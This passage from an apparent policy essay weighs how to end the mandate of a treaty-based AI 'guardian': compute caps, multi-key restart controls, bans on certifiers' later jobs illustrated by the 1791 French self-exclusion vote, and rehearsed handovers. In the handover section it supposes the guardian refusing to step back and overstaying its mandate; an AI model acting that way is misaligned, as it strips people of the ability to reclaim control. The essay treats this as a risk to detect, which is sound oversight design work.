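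A cap that applies only on exit day doesn't limit growth afterwards. If one actor started with 15% of total computing power and doubled its own every year, while everyone else's grew by 40% a year, it would hold 34% after three years and 51% after five. The inspectorate would need the authority to keep enforcing the cap after exit day. A cap on chips also doesn't address the advantage a laboratory could gain from a better training method it has kept secret.

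These limits are easiest to agree on early. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against a coup while they don't know who might stage one. When forty states sign the treaty, none of them can be sure which will be strongest in year thirty, but by year twenty-nine the leading state will know what it would lose under the cap.

### Dividing the guardian's machinery

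Dismantling the guardian's equipment would stop a faction from inheriting it, but nobody could then reinstate the guardian, and its successors would have to build their own inspection system from nothing. The case for destroying the equipment is stronger the more dangerous it is. That favors destroying the robots of Goertzel's nanny, which no elected government needs intact, but keeping the treaty guardian's inspection equipment, which the inspectorate needs.

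A compromise is to divide control. Suppose five blocs each hold one key, and any three keys can restart the guardian or its machinery. If a faction has an independent 20% chance of capturing each key, its chance of getting at least three is about 6%, compared with 20% if there were only one key. If each honest holder has an 80% chance of being able and willing to help in an emergency, at least three will do so 94% of the time. Requiring all five keys would almost rule out capture, but an honest restart would then succeed only 33% of the time. The keys have to control something physical, because a faction that can seize the computing centres and replace their locks doesn't need the keys.

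### The self-exclusion of 1791

Certifiers might also hope to profit from the exit they approve. A firm could promise a safety board member a directorship, or a government could offer a senior post in the new inspectorate. The mandate could bar certifiers from such jobs for ten years. France's first revolutionary parliament imposed a much broader ban on its own members.

In May 1791, the National Constituent Assembly was about to decide how France would elect its next legislature and what powers it would have. Maximilien Robespierre moved that no current member could sit in it. His debate with Cazalès and colleagues is recorded in *Reprise de la discussion sur l'organisation du Corps législatif*. He argued that a judge steps aside from a case in which he has even an indirect interest, and that the deputies, who were about to judge the cause of whole peoples, had to be free of ambition and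 of any suspicion of it.

Some deputies thought the next legislature would need experienced members. Robespierre replied that a nation of 25 million could easily find 720 people as good, since many citizens outside the Assembly had followed its work and knew the new laws. He compared the deputies, after two years in office, to victorious but tired athletes who should leave the field to fresh successors.

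The Assembly then hurried to a vote. Briois-Beaumetz asked for one day's delay, warning the deputies not to let their own virtue seduce them. Custine answered that the motion's opponents obviously wanted to be re-elected, which made further opposition embarrassing. The motion passed almost unanimously.

The rule removed one conflict of interest, but the people who voted for it had other interests. Elster (2011), in *Les décisions collectives (suite)*, argues that Robespierre wanted an inexperienced legislature so that power would pass to the radical political clubs. Conservatives hoped that a weak legislature would strengthen the king. Some deputies expected to lose their seats and welcomed a respectable excuse. Elster also allows that some were sincere, and had treated the vote in a 1995 article as an example of reason overcoming interest.

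According to the historian François Furet, whom Elster quotes, the ban sidelined Robespierre's experienced opponents, while the Paris activists kept the advantage of experience. A rule meant to stop people profiting from a transition therefore helped Robespierre, who had proposed it. The new legislature met in October 1791 and lasted less than a year. Inexperience was at most one cause of its failure, since war and the conflict with the king would have tested any legislature.

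Four years later, another French assembly, the Convention, went to the opposite extreme and reserved two thirds of the next legislature's seats for its own members. According to Napoleon & Empire's *13 vendemiaire*, voters approved this by 167,758 to 95,373, but royalists believed the vote was rigged and tried to overturn it by force. The earlier complete break had wasted experience, but guaranteeing seats made the transition look fraudulent.

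Banning the nine members of a safety board from senior posts would be far less disruptive than banning a whole parliament. The ban should not extend to everyone who had worked with the guardian, or the inspectorate would start without the people who knew most about its job. It would not stop members from accepting cash bribes or jobs for their relatives. It could also encourage delay, because members facing ten years without a senior post might prefer to stay on the board and keep asking for more evidence. Fixed terms would remove that incentive.

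### Keeping people able to govern

Dividing power among successors protects nobody if they cannot use it. The treaty's guardian leaves taxes, courts and borders to governments, so people would keep practising most of governing. But they would lose practice at finding and stopping dangerous AI projects, the skill they would need most when the guardian left. Under a guardian with a broader mandate, like Goertzel's, they could lose practice at much more of governing.

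This loss would be hard to see while the guardian was doing well. People learn to judge difficult work by doing similar work, and a government would probably hand over its hardest decisions first. Officials could keep writing sensible comments on the guardian's plans long after they had lost the ability to make such plans. Each year without a disaster would also make it harder to justify paying for human inspectors. If 5% of the remaining experienced staff retired each year and nobody replaced them, about 21% would be left after thirty years.

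Weak successors increase a faction's share of power after an exit, because nobody competent is there to oppose it. They also make it harder to judge whether to reinstate the guardian. If an honest but unskilled inspectorate let a dangerous project through, the exit would look engineered, and states might recall the guardian when they needed better inspectors instead.

People would therefore have to do some of the guardian's work from start to finish throughout its term. For example, human inspectors could handle a randomly chosen tenth of all cases without help, and the guardian could check their decisions a month later. If people missed 10% of forbidden projects and the guardian missed 1%, the overall share missed at first inspection would rise from 1% to 1.9%. The guardian would catch most of the additional misses a month later. That would be too late for projects that could do irreparable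 harm within the month, so the guardian would have to handle those cases itself.

### What a rehearsed handover could test

Every five years, the guardian could also step back completely for a month while the inspectorate ran everything. This rehearsal would show whether the inspectors could find hidden projects, whether governments obeyed their orders, and whether everyone knew who was in charge. It would also test reinstatement, including whether the guardian came back with only the powers the mandate allowed. If the guardian refused to step back, people would learn years before its mandate ended that it might overstay.

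Referees could hide harmless imitation projects for the inspectors to find. For the referees to be 95% confident that inspectors catch at least nine projects in ten, the inspectors would need to find 29 in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Hiding five in each of six rehearsals would provide enough tests, but few of the people who took part in year five would still be working in year thirty, so most of the tests should come near the end.

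A month-long rehearsal would give a faction a real opportunity if that was enough time to train a forbidden system or copy the guardian's files. The guardian could reduce this risk by watching without intervening, and by returning early if someone attempted anything it could not undo.

Rehearsals would reveal little about a patient faction, which has no reason to act when it knows the guardian will return in a month. Keeping secret which absence was permanent would not help much, because the faction could behave well for the month and act only if the guardian did not return.
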